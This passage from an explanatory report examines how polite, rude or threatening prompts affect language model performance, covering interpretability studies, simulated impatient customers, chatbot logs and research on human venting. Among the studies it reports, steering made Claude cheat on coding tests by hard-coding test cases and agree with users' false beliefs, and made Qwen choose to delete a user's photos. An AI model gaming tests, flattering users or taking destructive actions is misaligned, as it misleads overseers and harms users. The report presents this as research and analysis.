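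Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* why a model would learn about emotion from text. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing how a person feels helps the model predict what they will write next. The model could use the same information when it replies to a frustrated user.

If this is where the tone effect comes from, it should already appear in a base model, before any instruction training. It should also vary between languages and kinds of text, since people follow different conventions in exams, online forums and customer service. Yin and colleagues found differences between English, Chinese and Japanese, which is consistent with that. But the rudest prompt hardly lowered the score of Llama 2's base version, so any effect there can only be small.

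A more direct test would compare the quality of replies to polite and rude questions in the training text. Outside researchers could do this only for models whose developers publish that text.

### Training on instructions and preferences

Instruction training and human feedback could also make a model sensitive to tone. The people who compare replies may prefer ones that sympathize with an upset user, apologize to an angry one or refuse to continue after abuse. The training would then teach the model to adjust its replies to the user's mood. This is useful in conversation, but it could also affect the answer to a physics question, where mood is irrelevant.

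If this explanation is right, a model's finished version should be more sensitive to tone than its base version. In the clearest example, the rudest English prompt sharply lowered the score of Llama 2's finished version. Refusals probably caused part of that drop, and developers could have deliberately trained the model to refuse.

The two kinds of training may also work together. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers rewarded and punished several language models for their moves through a maze, then compared the models' internal activity on rewarded and punished routes. The pattern linked to punishment also made words about failure more likely and resembled the patterns for negative emotions. The researchers argue that this pattern already existed in the base model as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its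 goals, and that the later training used it. Similarly, a base model could learn what an insult means, and later training could determine how much the insult affects the reply.

### Tone and the amount of reasoning

Some models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the amount can vary with the prompt. In their May paper, Dobariya and Kumar propose that tone affects how much. Their diagram shows a generic model that classifies prompts by complexity and then enters one of five reasoning modes. The model answers simple tasks directly and generates a hidden chain of reasoning for complex ones.

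They suggest that tone can also affect which mode the model uses. In their account, a plain prompt may leave the model in a fast mode with little reasoning, and rudeness or pressure may trigger more. Flattery may make the model more inclined to agree with the user. A threat may make it use its reasoning for safety checks instead of the question, which is how they explain GPT-5-nano's 11-point loss. They suggest that the threat triggered deeper reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did slightly better under threat.

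Dobariya and Kumar call these modes speculative and note that outsiders can't easily test the idea on closed commercial models. Under the framework, a threat can cause either useful reasoning or useless safety checks, depending on the model. The framework can therefore explain a gain or a loss after the fact, but it can't firmly predict either until someone measures what the model is doing.

They also point out that the Gemini 2.5 models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This routing determines which parameters the model uses, not how many reasoning tokens it generates, so it isn't evidence that tone changes the amount of reasoning.

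Their evidence is the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times between tones. Response times can also depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so token counts are a better measure. In the July test, where the reasoning was visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more after a threat than after a neutral prompt but was less accurate.

If the amount of reasoning causes the tone effect, the effect should disappear when researchers hold that amount constant. This explanation can't apply to the first Penn State test, because GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning stage and had to reply with a single letter.

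### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the processes behind its replies. As the model handles each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as anger. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present. They can also add it to the activations while the model generates text, which is called steering.

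Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for the directions of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experiences it. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become clear. The direction for an emotion is the difference between its own average and the average for all the emotions:

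direction for an emotion = average activations in its stories − average across all emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional text. To check that the directions respond to more than vocabulary, they changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol. The score for "terrified" was higher when the dose was dangerous, though the message contained no words expressing fear.

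One of their tests resembles the experiments with emotional prefixes. A user writes that their ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then asks, in the same words each time, for advice about an anniversary party. In the model's later layers, the score for "happy" still differed between the two messages while the model processed the identical text, especially just before the reply. An emotional opening can therefore change how a model processes the words that follow. However, the state of the marriage is relevant to the answer, unlike an insult before an arithmetic problem, and the test did not measure accuracy.

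The team also compared the model before and after instruction and preference training. When a prompt called the model wise and "basically perfect", training lowered the scores for "happy" and "jubilant" at the start of the reply and raised those for "uneasy" and "troubled". The base model replied that it was flattered, while the trained one replied that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". This supports the idea that training changes how a model responds to tone. However, training shifted the emotion scores similarly for neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90. Much of the change may therefore be a generally more subdued manner, regardless of the user's mood.

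#### What steering changed

Steering experiments show that these directions affect behaviour. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve honestly and counted how often it cheated, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. They varied the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of the activations' typical size. Across that range, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% with the "desperate" direction and fell from about 65% to about 10% with "calm". In the example they describe for "desperate", the model cheated without any visible sign of emotion in its text.

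When users expressed improbable beliefs, steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to agree, and steering it away from these emotions made its replies harsher. If a prompt's tone changed the same activation directions strongly enough, it could affect whether a model corrects a user's mistake. But these experiments added the directions artificially, so they do not show how far an ordinary insult or compliment would move the activations, or whether that would be enough to change an answer.

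#### Why this does not show that Claude has feelings

The researchers obtained the directions from stories about fictional characters. The same directions are active when the model processes the emotions of a user, a character or the assistant it plays, so a high score for "sad" does not mean that the model is sad. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

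The scores also follow the emotion that is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's sadness usually lasts from one sentence to the next. The team looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters hid or did not express their emotions. The classifier worked on similar conversations but poorly on ordinary text, so they did not treat it as evidence of such a state. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles an emotional person's. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

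### A pain direction in open models

Insults and threats may affect a model in different ways. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested this with 25 open-weight models. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral subjects. To find a direction for pain in each model, they subtracted the average activations for the control sentences from those for the pain sentences, and removed patterns that were prominent among the control sentences.

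They then measured this direction in 420 short conversations. Scores are in standard deviations from each model's average across the whole set. Conversations with anger and insults directed at the model scored +0.64, while neutral ones averaged −0.35 and those about a user's suffering −0.60. Threats to shut the model down scored only +0.23 for pain but +0.70 for fear. Studies that combine insults and threats in one hostile tone, as the seven-tone Penn State test did, may therefore be mixing cues with different effects inside the model.

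The target of an insult matters as well as its vocabulary. When the researchers rewrote hostile messages so that users aimed the hostility at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"), the pain scores fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each kind of message. Tools that score only a prompt's vocabulary would miss much of this difference.

#### Destructive choices and factual accuracy

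The researchers ran the steering tests on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first trained the models further to stop answering questions about pain with a standard denial, then gave them a series of choices between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model picked the first option. The random directions are a control for the effect of disturbing the activations at all.

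| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Give a low-effort answer, or a thorough one | 3% | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with the pain direction made destructive choices much more common but hardly affected the choice between a true and a false answer. It also made low-effort answers more common, but the fear direction and random directions did too, so any disturbance may have this effect.

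Tagliabue and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pain direction and 137 without it. This suggests that a strong change in the direction need not damage factual recall, though a test of this size could miss a change of a few points, which is as large as most tone effects. Steering lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%, so the smaller model's result may not apply to other models.

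Hostile prompts alone did not reproduce the destructive choices. The researchers took 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, then offered it a button that would delete the user's photos. Without steering, the model never chose the button in 560 trials. An insult raises the score for pain, but has a much smaller effect than adding the direction artificially. The researchers note that deleting photos is extreme, and that hostility might still affect milder choices.

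#### Why this does not show that the models suffer

People and animals in pain usually try to make it stop, but the models did not. When one button was described as relieving pain and the other did nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model chose relief less often with pain steering (56% of cases) than without it (86%). CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* gives the study a title ending in "Act to Relieve It". The title of the 31 October 2026 version ends in "Act on It", and that version's results do not support the claim that the models act to relieve pain.

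The destructive choices may not reflect a preference either. On 52% of prompts, the steered model chose the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse. The effects also depended on a narrow range of steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength they depended on which button came first.

The direction could represent the concept of pain, or a character in pain whom the model is playing. The researchers consider both possibilities and say they have not shown that the models are conscious. The finding matters for the study of tone because it shows that models distinguish abuse directed at them from other negative text, whether or not they feel anything.

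### Reported anxiety in GPT-4

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's activations, but they can ask the model questions about its state. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), by Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, used the model's answers to track state anxiety, which is how anxious someone is at a particular moment rather than in general. GPT-4's reported anxiety rose after it received traumatic stories. Mindfulness exercises then lowered the reported level, though not to where it had started.

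This shows that earlier text can change later replies and that calming text can partly reverse the change, but not that GPT-4 felt anxious. A model that generates likely continuations should give more anxious answers after a frightening story, much as it would write a tense next chapter, and more relaxed answers after a relaxation exercise. The score measures the content of those answers, and nobody can compare it with a racing heart or any other sign of anxiety that a person would have.

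The study is also only indirectly relevant to rude prompts, because it used traumatic stories rather than insults and measured reported anxiety rather than accuracy. The University of Zurich, where some of the researchers work, said in its announcement that the effect of such emotional changes on performance was still an open question.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary tone separately from length and directness, which usually change with it. It could use three tones (polite, neutral and hostile), two prefix lengths, and both direct and indirect requests. For example, "Please give the answer" is polite and direct, while "I wonder whether even you could manage this one" is hostile and indirect. Each prompt would run with no reasoning, with a fixed number of reasoning tokens, and with the amount left to the model. Each of the 36 combinations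 should have several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

The researchers would use irrelevant prefixes as a control. Some should be random words, which are unfamiliar and have no tone. Others should be ordinary sentences of the same length, such as "The library opens at nine on weekdays." The researchers would also record the perplexity of every prefix. They could test the effects of training by comparing the base and finished versions of an open model.

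| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Every token enters the calculation | Nonsense changes as many answers as insults do, with no consistent direction |
| Familiar wording works better | Accuracy falls as perplexity rises, even among prompts with the same tone |
| Tone stands in for directness or length | The tone effect disappears between prompts that are equally direct and equally long |
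| Human writing links tone to the quality of replies | The base version already shows the tone effect |
| Later training teaches a response to mood | The finished version shows a much larger tone effect than the base version |
| Tone changes the amount of reasoning | The tone effect appears when the model sets the amount and disappears when the amount is fixed |

The last comparison needs a difference between two differences:

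effect through reasoning = (hostile − neutral, amount left to the model) − (hostile − neutral, amount fixed)

If hostile prompts scored 4 points above neutral ones when the model set the amount of reasoning, and the same as neutral ones when that amount was fixed, the difference between the two effects would be 4 points, and reasoning would account for the whole effect. Comparing two effects takes more questions than measuring one because both contain random variation. Under the more favourable assumptions used earlier for the 50-question test, detecting a single 4-point effect takes about 390 questions. Detecting a 4-point difference between two such effects would take about twice as many if they varied independently.

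With an open model, researchers could also test whether emotion directions cause the tone effect by leaving the insult in the prompt and removing the corresponding direction from the activations. If the tone effect disappeared, but removing a random direction made no difference, the model's representation of emotion would be the likely cause. If the effect remained, something else about the added words would be the more likely cause.

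## Impatient and abusive users in simulated and real conversations

In most experiments on tone, the insult comes before the question, so it isn't a reaction to anything the model did. Real users tend to get angry after something has gone wrong, when the conversation may already include a wrong answer or a misunderstood request, or be missing a detail. Any of these problems can affect the next reply as much as the anger does.

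Some researchers study such conversations by using language models to simulate customers. The model under test is an agent, meaning that it can act as well as talk, for instance by changing a booking through a program. A simulation can give the same task to a calm customer and an angry one, which rarely happens in real life.

### How a simulated user becomes impatient

The simplest way to simulate a difficult user is to describe the user's character in the prompt of the model that plays them. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with others. They found that the described trait faded in 94.3% of conversations, so a customer who started out impatient usually calmed down for no reason. They therefore used steering, the technique Anthropic's researchers applied to emotions in Claude. The team found a direction in the user model's activations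 for each of four traits (impatience, confusion, skepticism and incoherence) and added it while the model wrote the customer's messages. With steering, the trait grew stronger in 52.4% of conversations and stayed level in 24.8%.

*AgentWorld* (2026) builds simulated users from personality scores between 0 and 1. A user with 0.1 for agreeableness and 0.9 for neuroticism is confrontational and reacts emotionally. Developers can generate hundreds of users with scores around a chosen average, which lets them test an agent on a mostly disagreeable group.

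In both systems, the user is difficult from the start. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user's anger depends on events. An outburst becomes more likely each time the agent reports a failure, or still hasn't finished after the user has supplied all the necessary information. In an outburst, the user abuses the agent, threatens it or demands that it hurry, for example "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!", and then remains cynical for the rest of the conversation. When nine people compared this simulator with one that relied on a description alone, they preferred the event-based impatience 83.3% of the time.

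### How far success falls

He and colleagues took their airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests by reading and changing a company's database. They added 35 tasks in telecoms and remote healthcare. The table gives the per cent change in each agent's performance when the simulated user had one of the traits.

| Domain | Agent | Impatience | Confusion | Skepticism | Incoherence |
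|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −16.9 | −11.0 | −12.2 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | −4.4 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −9.5 | −11.8 | −7.1 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | −2.6 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −25.9 | −34.2 | −29.2 | −22.9 |
| Retail | Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −45.7 | −21.9 | −21.4 |
| Telecoms and healthcare | GLM-4.5 | −3.9 | −16.8 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
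| Telecoms and healthcare | GPT-4o | −16.9 | −14.0 | −11.5 | −8.7 |
| Telecoms and healthcare | Kimi K2 | −14.7 | −18.1 | −11.4 | −4.5 |

Averaged over the nine rows, impatience reduced performance by 13% and confusion by 18%. These losses are much larger than most of the tone effects on multiple-choice tests, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The preprint reports average losses of 2% to 30%, depending on the agent and domain, while the version He, Kumar and colleagues (2026) published at a conference in July reports 4% to 20%.

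The traits also change the simulated customer's behavior as well as tone. In one example, a skeptical customer gives information only if the agent keeps asking. Kimi K2 didn't keep asking and failed the task, though it had succeeded with the ordinary simulated customer. A courteous customer who withheld the same information could have caused the same failure.

Shim and colleagues removed this difficulty by repeating any conversation in which the simulated user left out something the task required. They used 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and 157 tasks from τ-bench. An agent succeeded only if the database ended up exactly as it should. The table gives percentage success rates over four attempts per task.

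| Agent | MultiWOZ, cooperative user | MultiWOZ, impatient user | τ-bench, cooperative user | τ-bench, impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 21.8 | 17.8 |

Impatience lowered success in nine of the ten comparisons. The average drop across all ten was 4.4 points, a relative loss of about 11%, which was the smallest among the four kinds of difficult behaviour studied. Users who wandered off the subject, for example by asking a booking agent where to go first on a trip, caused an average loss of 29%. Some of them also complained when the agent ignored their small talk, so that figure partly reflects displeasure.

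All five agents apologized far more often to impatient users. An agent had 30 steps to finish a task, and each apology used one up without advancing the booking. The delay could trigger another outburst. Shim and colleagues use this to explain why performance fell the most for the two Qwen models and Llama, which apologized most. They attribute the apologies to training on human preferences. If they are right, the harm comes from how the agent handles anger, and its ability to do the task may be intact.

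GPT-4.1-mini handled impatient users well but did worse when their messages were also very short or broke off in the middle. Its success rate on MultiWOZ was 90.7% with impatient users, 88.2% with users who sent such incomplete messages, and 80.1% with impatient users who also sent incomplete messages. The combination lowered the success rate by 12.6 points, almost twice the sum of the two separate drops.

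#### Separating anger from vagueness

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support for online shops, varied the user's emotion, patience and clarity independently. Alibaba's Qwen-Max played the customer and GPT-4o played the agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| User | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Impatient and clear | 48.1 | 46.6 |
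| Patient and vague | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0 | 40.0 |

Anger lowered success by about 2.5 points on average across the four rows, compared with about 6 points for impatience and 8 for vagueness. The test had only 20 tasks, which the researchers picked because the user's persona affected them strongly, so none of these figures is precise. Still, success was higher with an angry customer who explained the problem clearly than with a calm one who didn't.

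Simulated customers may also react differently from real ones. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which the user's goals conflicted with the AI's, then had real people talk to AI agents configured the same way. The simulations reproduced personality types fairly well, but they may have missed how strongly people respond to the AI's behavior. Real anger is largely a response to that behavior, so a simulation could get its timing or strength wrong.

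### Searchable's eight million messages

In November 2026, the British marketing-analytics company Searchable published an analysis of more than 8 million messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Searchable tracks how visible brands are in AI answers. The users were American and had agreed to share their messages, which covered September 2025 to September 2026.

Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports that 33% of a volunteer panel had sent at least one swear word, insult or slur to a chatbot during the year. That includes both people who swore once and people who swear every day. CNews reported the figure as "more than a third" of Americans, but 33% is slightly less than a third, and volunteers who let a company read their messages may not be typical.

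Most of the known triggers were failures by the chatbot. It had not followed instructions in 19% of cases, given a wrong answer in 18% and misunderstood the request in 15%. According to CNews, a Searchable representative also said that 8% of the abusive messages came straight after a refusal or a lecture about safety rules. The refusals mostly concerned images, often of real people, and song lyrics in the style of a particular performer.

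CNews also reports that men used 22 abusive words per 10,000 and women 16.5. People aged 35 to 44 used 21.7, compared with 13.3 among those aged 18 to 24. These differences could reflect what each group uses chatbots for as well as its manners, since people who rely on chatbots for difficult work have more occasions to lose patience.

Searchable then compared complaints that contained swearing or insults with complaints in plain language. Press accounts attach the figures 35% and 24% to different outcomes, and both versions are correct:

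| Outcome | Complaint with swearing or insults | Plain complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply fixed the problem | 24% | 35% |
| The problem was still unresolved at the end of the conversation | 35% | 24% |

The same two numbers appear in reverse order by coincidence. The second row isn't derived from the first, because a later reply can fix a problem that the very next reply did not.

Everyone in the table was complaining, including the users CNews describes as more restrained than the rude ones when it reports the first row. The figures therefore don't cover users who had no complaint or prompts that open with "please".

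Counting offensive words is only a rough measure of hostility to a chatbot. It can include "Fix this damn spreadsheet," which insults no one, and miss an insult like "I see you can't read." Researchers face a similar problem if they use a general toxicity filter to study abuse in public collections of conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. These filters are built to catch many kinds of harmful content, so they can flag a polite request for a violent story.

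### Why the gap does not show that swearing makes answers worse

Rude complaints and unsolved problems occur together in the data, but this doesn't establish that rudeness causes the failures. TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* makes that causal claim in its headline, which says being rude to AI "makes it less likely to fix your problems". As Tom's Guide pointed out, people may swear more when the task is hard or the conversation has already gone badly.

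An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose users complain about 1,000 easy problems and 700 hard ones, and swear in 100 of the complaints about easy problems and 400 of those about hard ones. The next reply fixes 40% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, whatever the tone.

| Problem | Complaints with swearing | Fixed | Plain complaints | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
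| Easy | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Hard | 400 | 80 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 120 (24%) | 1,200 | 420 (35%) |

The bottom row matches Searchable's figures exactly, although swearing has no effect in either of the rows above it. Hard problems make up 80% of the complaints with swearing and 25% of the plain ones, which lowers the average for complaints with swearing. Statisticians call this confounding, because the difficulty of the problem influences both the swearing and the outcome.

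Difficulty explains the whole 11-point gap in the example only because it is strongly linked to swearing. If users swore in 20% of complaints about easy problems and 40% of complaints about hard ones, difficulty would produce a gap of only about 5 points, and something else would have to explain the rest. A link stronger than the example's would produce a gap larger than 11 points, and the observed gap could then even hide a benefit from swearing.

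Besides difficulty, earlier failures in the conversation could be a confounder. A user who has already corrected the chatbot three times is more likely to swear than one who is correcting it for the first time, and three failed attempts suggest that a fourth may fail too. Complaints also differ in how much information they contain. Some identify the error, such as "the total in the last column is wrong", while others, such as "you idiot", don't. Chris Donnelly, Searchable's chief executive, told Tom's Guide that an insult gives a chatbot "nothing to work with". If this difference in information accounts for the gap, users could get better results by describing the error, even if they also swear.

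The scoring may also have contributed. An AI model judged whether each complaint had been resolved. If it treated continued anger as a sign of failure, it could have marked an adequate reply to an angry user as unsuccessful.

### A comparison that would remove the problem

Researchers could take real conversations, stop each one just before the user complains, and send the model different versions of the complaint:

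- "I asked for 200 words and you wrote 400."
- "You useless idiot, I asked for 200 words and you wrote 400."
- "You useless idiot."

The problem and the conversation so far would be the same in every version, so neither could explain a difference between the replies. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the insult, and comparing the last two would show the effect of leaving out the correction. People or programs that see only the original request and the new reply could judge whether the reply fixes the problem.

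Suppose that adding the insult turned 19% of the complaints from fixed to unfixed and 8% from unfixed to fixed, a net loss of 11 points. By the formula used earlier for the 50-question test, about 170 complaints would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. The method measures only the next reply, though. To follow a conversation to its end, researchers would have to simulate the user's later messages or recruit people to write them.

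Analysts could run a weaker version with existing logs by comparing complaints from the same user, to the same model, about the same kind of error and after the same number of failed attempts. This would remove some of the confounding, but two coding errors with the same label can still differ greatly in difficulty.

Shim and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding in advance which simulated users could become impatient and running every task with both kinds of user. Comparing conversations with and without an outburst would have introduced the same bias as in Searchable, because their simulated users lose their temper when the agent is already failing.

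### What people say about their manners

In Tidio's 2025 survey, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing, about twice the share in Searchable's logs. They said they swore out of frustration, according to TechRadar. Most people in Future's 2024 survey called themselves polite to AI, and some of that politeness is probably habit. In TechRadar's article on the Searchable data, the writer says she is polite to chatbots because that is how she speaks to most people.

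More people admit to swearing in the survey than the logs show, which is surprising because people usually understate behaviour they think reflects badly on them. The difference in scope may explain part of this. Tidio's figure includes anyone who has ever sworn at a chatbot, while Searchable examined one year and three services, and so would miss swearing at an airline's support bot. Volunteers who know a company will analyse their messages may also be more careful about what they type.

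Logs also contain only what people send. Someone who curses at the screen and then types "That's still wrong, please try again" could truthfully say in a survey that they had sworn at a chatbot, but Searchable would count the message as a plain complaint.

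## What hostile prompting does to the people who write and read it

Searchable's logs record whether a chatbot fixed a problem, but not how users felt after swearing at it. Dobariya and Kumar warned about harms to people, but didn't measure those harms either.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on punching bags, staged rudeness and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. None of the studies below had people send hostile prompts to a language model and then measured a change in those people.

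| Possible harm | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Writing insults makes the writer angrier | Experiments with angry people and punching bags | Tested only in a related setting, with mixed results |
| Reading insults makes people feel or perform worse | Staged rudeness between people | Shown only in a related setting |
| Rudeness to machines spreads to people | Voice assistants, and a GPT-4 experiment without insults | Tested only in related settings, with mixed results |
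| People with a courteous style get worse answers | Tone tests with prompts that researchers wrote | Argued from those tests, which did not compare groups of users |
| Insults make a product less accessible | Dobariya and Kumar's warning | Argued only |

### Whether swearing at a chatbot relieves anger

According to catharsis theory, which draws on Freud, anger builds up like pressure and people need to let it out. In Berkowitz's cognitive neoassociation theory, memory links aggressive thoughts to angry feelings and impulses, so an aggressive act brings up more of them. Insulting a chatbot would therefore relieve some of the user's anger under catharsis theory, but prolong it under Berkowitz's.

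*Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested the two theories on 600 students. Each wrote a short essay and got it back with terrible ratings and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student. A third then hit a punching bag while looking at a photo of the supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. The students rated their anger on 15 adjectives, for a total between 15 and 75. They also played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise, and the aggression score combines the loudness and length of the blasts.

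| Group | Anger | Aggression (average = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Punching bag, thinking about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |
| Punching bag, thinking about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Sitting quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 |

The students who thought about their critic were significantly angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly, by about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. Those who thought about fitness did not differ significantly from the quiet group on either measure.

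Bushman concluded that doing nothing works better than venting. His results also suggest that what people think about matters more than whether they hit something. The fitness group hit the bag more often than the group with the critic's photo, yet felt less angry. No group thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the experiment can't show whether punching added to the effect of brooding.

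Swearing at a chatbot probably keeps the user's mind on what went wrong, much as the photo did. Bushman also describes an experiment by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) that used writing instead of punching. Students read a story about a professor treating a student unfairly. Those who then spent 20 minutes writing about their own thoughts and feelings ended up angrier than those who wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. A typed insult takes only a few seconds, though, so any effect could be much smaller.

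Venting at a chatbot could be more effective than hitting a punching bag, because the chatbot made the mistake that caused the anger, while the bag only stands in for the person responsible. Geen and Quanty concluded in a 1977 review, which Bushman cites, that venting can reduce physical arousal if people direct it at whoever provoked them and expect no retaliation. A chatbot that has just given a wrong answer meets both conditions. But they also concluded that venting does not reduce later aggression, so a user could feel calmer after swearing at a chatbot and still be just as likely to snap at a colleague.

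#### What the larger body of research found

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 research reports covering 10,189 participants. It measured effects as Hedges's g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, where a negative value means less anger or aggression. Calming activities such as meditation and breathing exercises had an average g of −0.63. Activities that raise arousal, such as running or hitting a bag, had a g of −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09.

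On average, punching or kicking an object made no clear difference in either direction (g = −0.13, interval from −0.30 to 0.03). These results contradict the idea that venting cures anger, but they don't support Bushman's earlier comparison of venting to putting out a fire with gasoline.

The evidence for calming down instead is also weaker for people a chatbot has just annoyed. Calming activities had an effect size (g) of −0.68 among participants whom researchers had not provoked, but only −0.22 among those they had, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless write in their discussion that calming activities worked even for provoked participants.

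They searched for studies of writing, trolling and flaming (sending hostile messages online), but they report no results for typed insults. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of how people treat AI, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) mention a closer comparison, a study in which some people wrote down their angry feelings and others wrote to the person who had angered them. Writing to the person worked better, but neither relieved the anger. Guingrich and Graziano infer that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people". This goes further than the study's result, because failing to relieve anger is not the same as increasing aggression.

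#### Insults from people who aren't angry

Someone who pastes in an insult because they have read that it improves accuracy has no anger to vent, so this research doesn't apply to them. They may still dislike doing it. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* describes a survey by Future in which 82% of polite American users said they were polite because it is nice to be. That group is about 55% of all American AI users surveyed, and the equivalent British share is 59%.

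Users who weren't polite said they either wanted to keep their requests short or saw no point in courtesy. Neither is a reason to add insults such as "you poor creature", so most of them would have to write in an unfamiliar way to use the most hostile Penn State prompts. The survey had no question about whether doing so would upset them.

### The effect on people who read the insult

Some colleagues and developers have to read other people's hostile prompts. The closest research on how this affects them is about people who see one person being rude to another.

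Porath and Erez (2011) summarize several years of their experiments in *How rudeness takes its toll*. They first studied the targets of rudeness. After an experimenter belittled students at the participants' university, participants solved 33% fewer anagrams and came up with 39% fewer creative uses for a brick. Hostile prompts are aimed at the model, however, so people who read them are more like bystanders.

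Porath and Erez studied bystanders in three further experiments, published as *Overlooked but not untouched* (2009). Students watched a researcher scold someone for arriving late, or one student berate another for taking too long over a consent form. The victims were actors. Students who saw the rudeness did 20% worse on anagrams than those who did not, and had nearly 30% fewer ideas for using a brick. Afterwards, 25% of them volunteered to help with something, compared with 51% of those who had not seen it. They also suggested more violent uses for the brick, and were more likely to unscramble "remdue" as "murder" than as "demure". Worse mood accounted for at least part of the drop in performance.

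A rude prompt may affect its readers less than these scenes affected the students. The students saw what looked like a real person being humiliated, and they may have feared that they would be next. People who read insults aimed at a chatbot have neither reason for distress. Porath and Erez also found that rudeness did less harm to witnesses' performance on the anagrams when they were competing with the victim. Jarrett (2009) notes in *The harm caused by witnessing rudeness* that the harmful effects shrank but did not disappear. People who see a chatbot as a tool may care even less about it than they would about a rival.

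Rude words may have some effect even when no one is being rude in person. Porath and Erez mention that people who completed sentences containing some rude words showed less selective attention (the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest) than people whose sentences had only neutral words. This is the closest of their results to reading a hostile prompt, but they report it in one sentence, without a sample size or effect size.

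The chatbot's behaviour may also affect how readers judge the insult. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) tested polite and impolite people with polite and impolite robots. The robot's manners changed how the person's manners affected ratings of the robot's behaviour as fair, justifiable, competent and responsive. These ratings measure opinions of the robot rather than anyone's well-being, but a reader might similarly react less to an insult after a rude or useless reply than after a good one.

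All the experiments on witnessed rudeness tested people soon after a single incident, but a developer might read the same insulting system prompt every working day for a year. They could stop noticing it or come to dread opening the file, and a short experiment can't show which.

### Carry-over from machines to people

Ben Wood, an analyst at CCS Insight, told TechRadar that if disrespect towards AI assistants becomes acceptable, it will "start to leech into interpersonal interactions". He offered no data for this prediction. Guingrich and Graziano divide the possible effects into two kinds. People who abuse a chatbot might behave better towards other people afterwards (relief), or they might get used to abuse and behave worse (practice). They think practice is more likely, and that it can also strengthen good habits.

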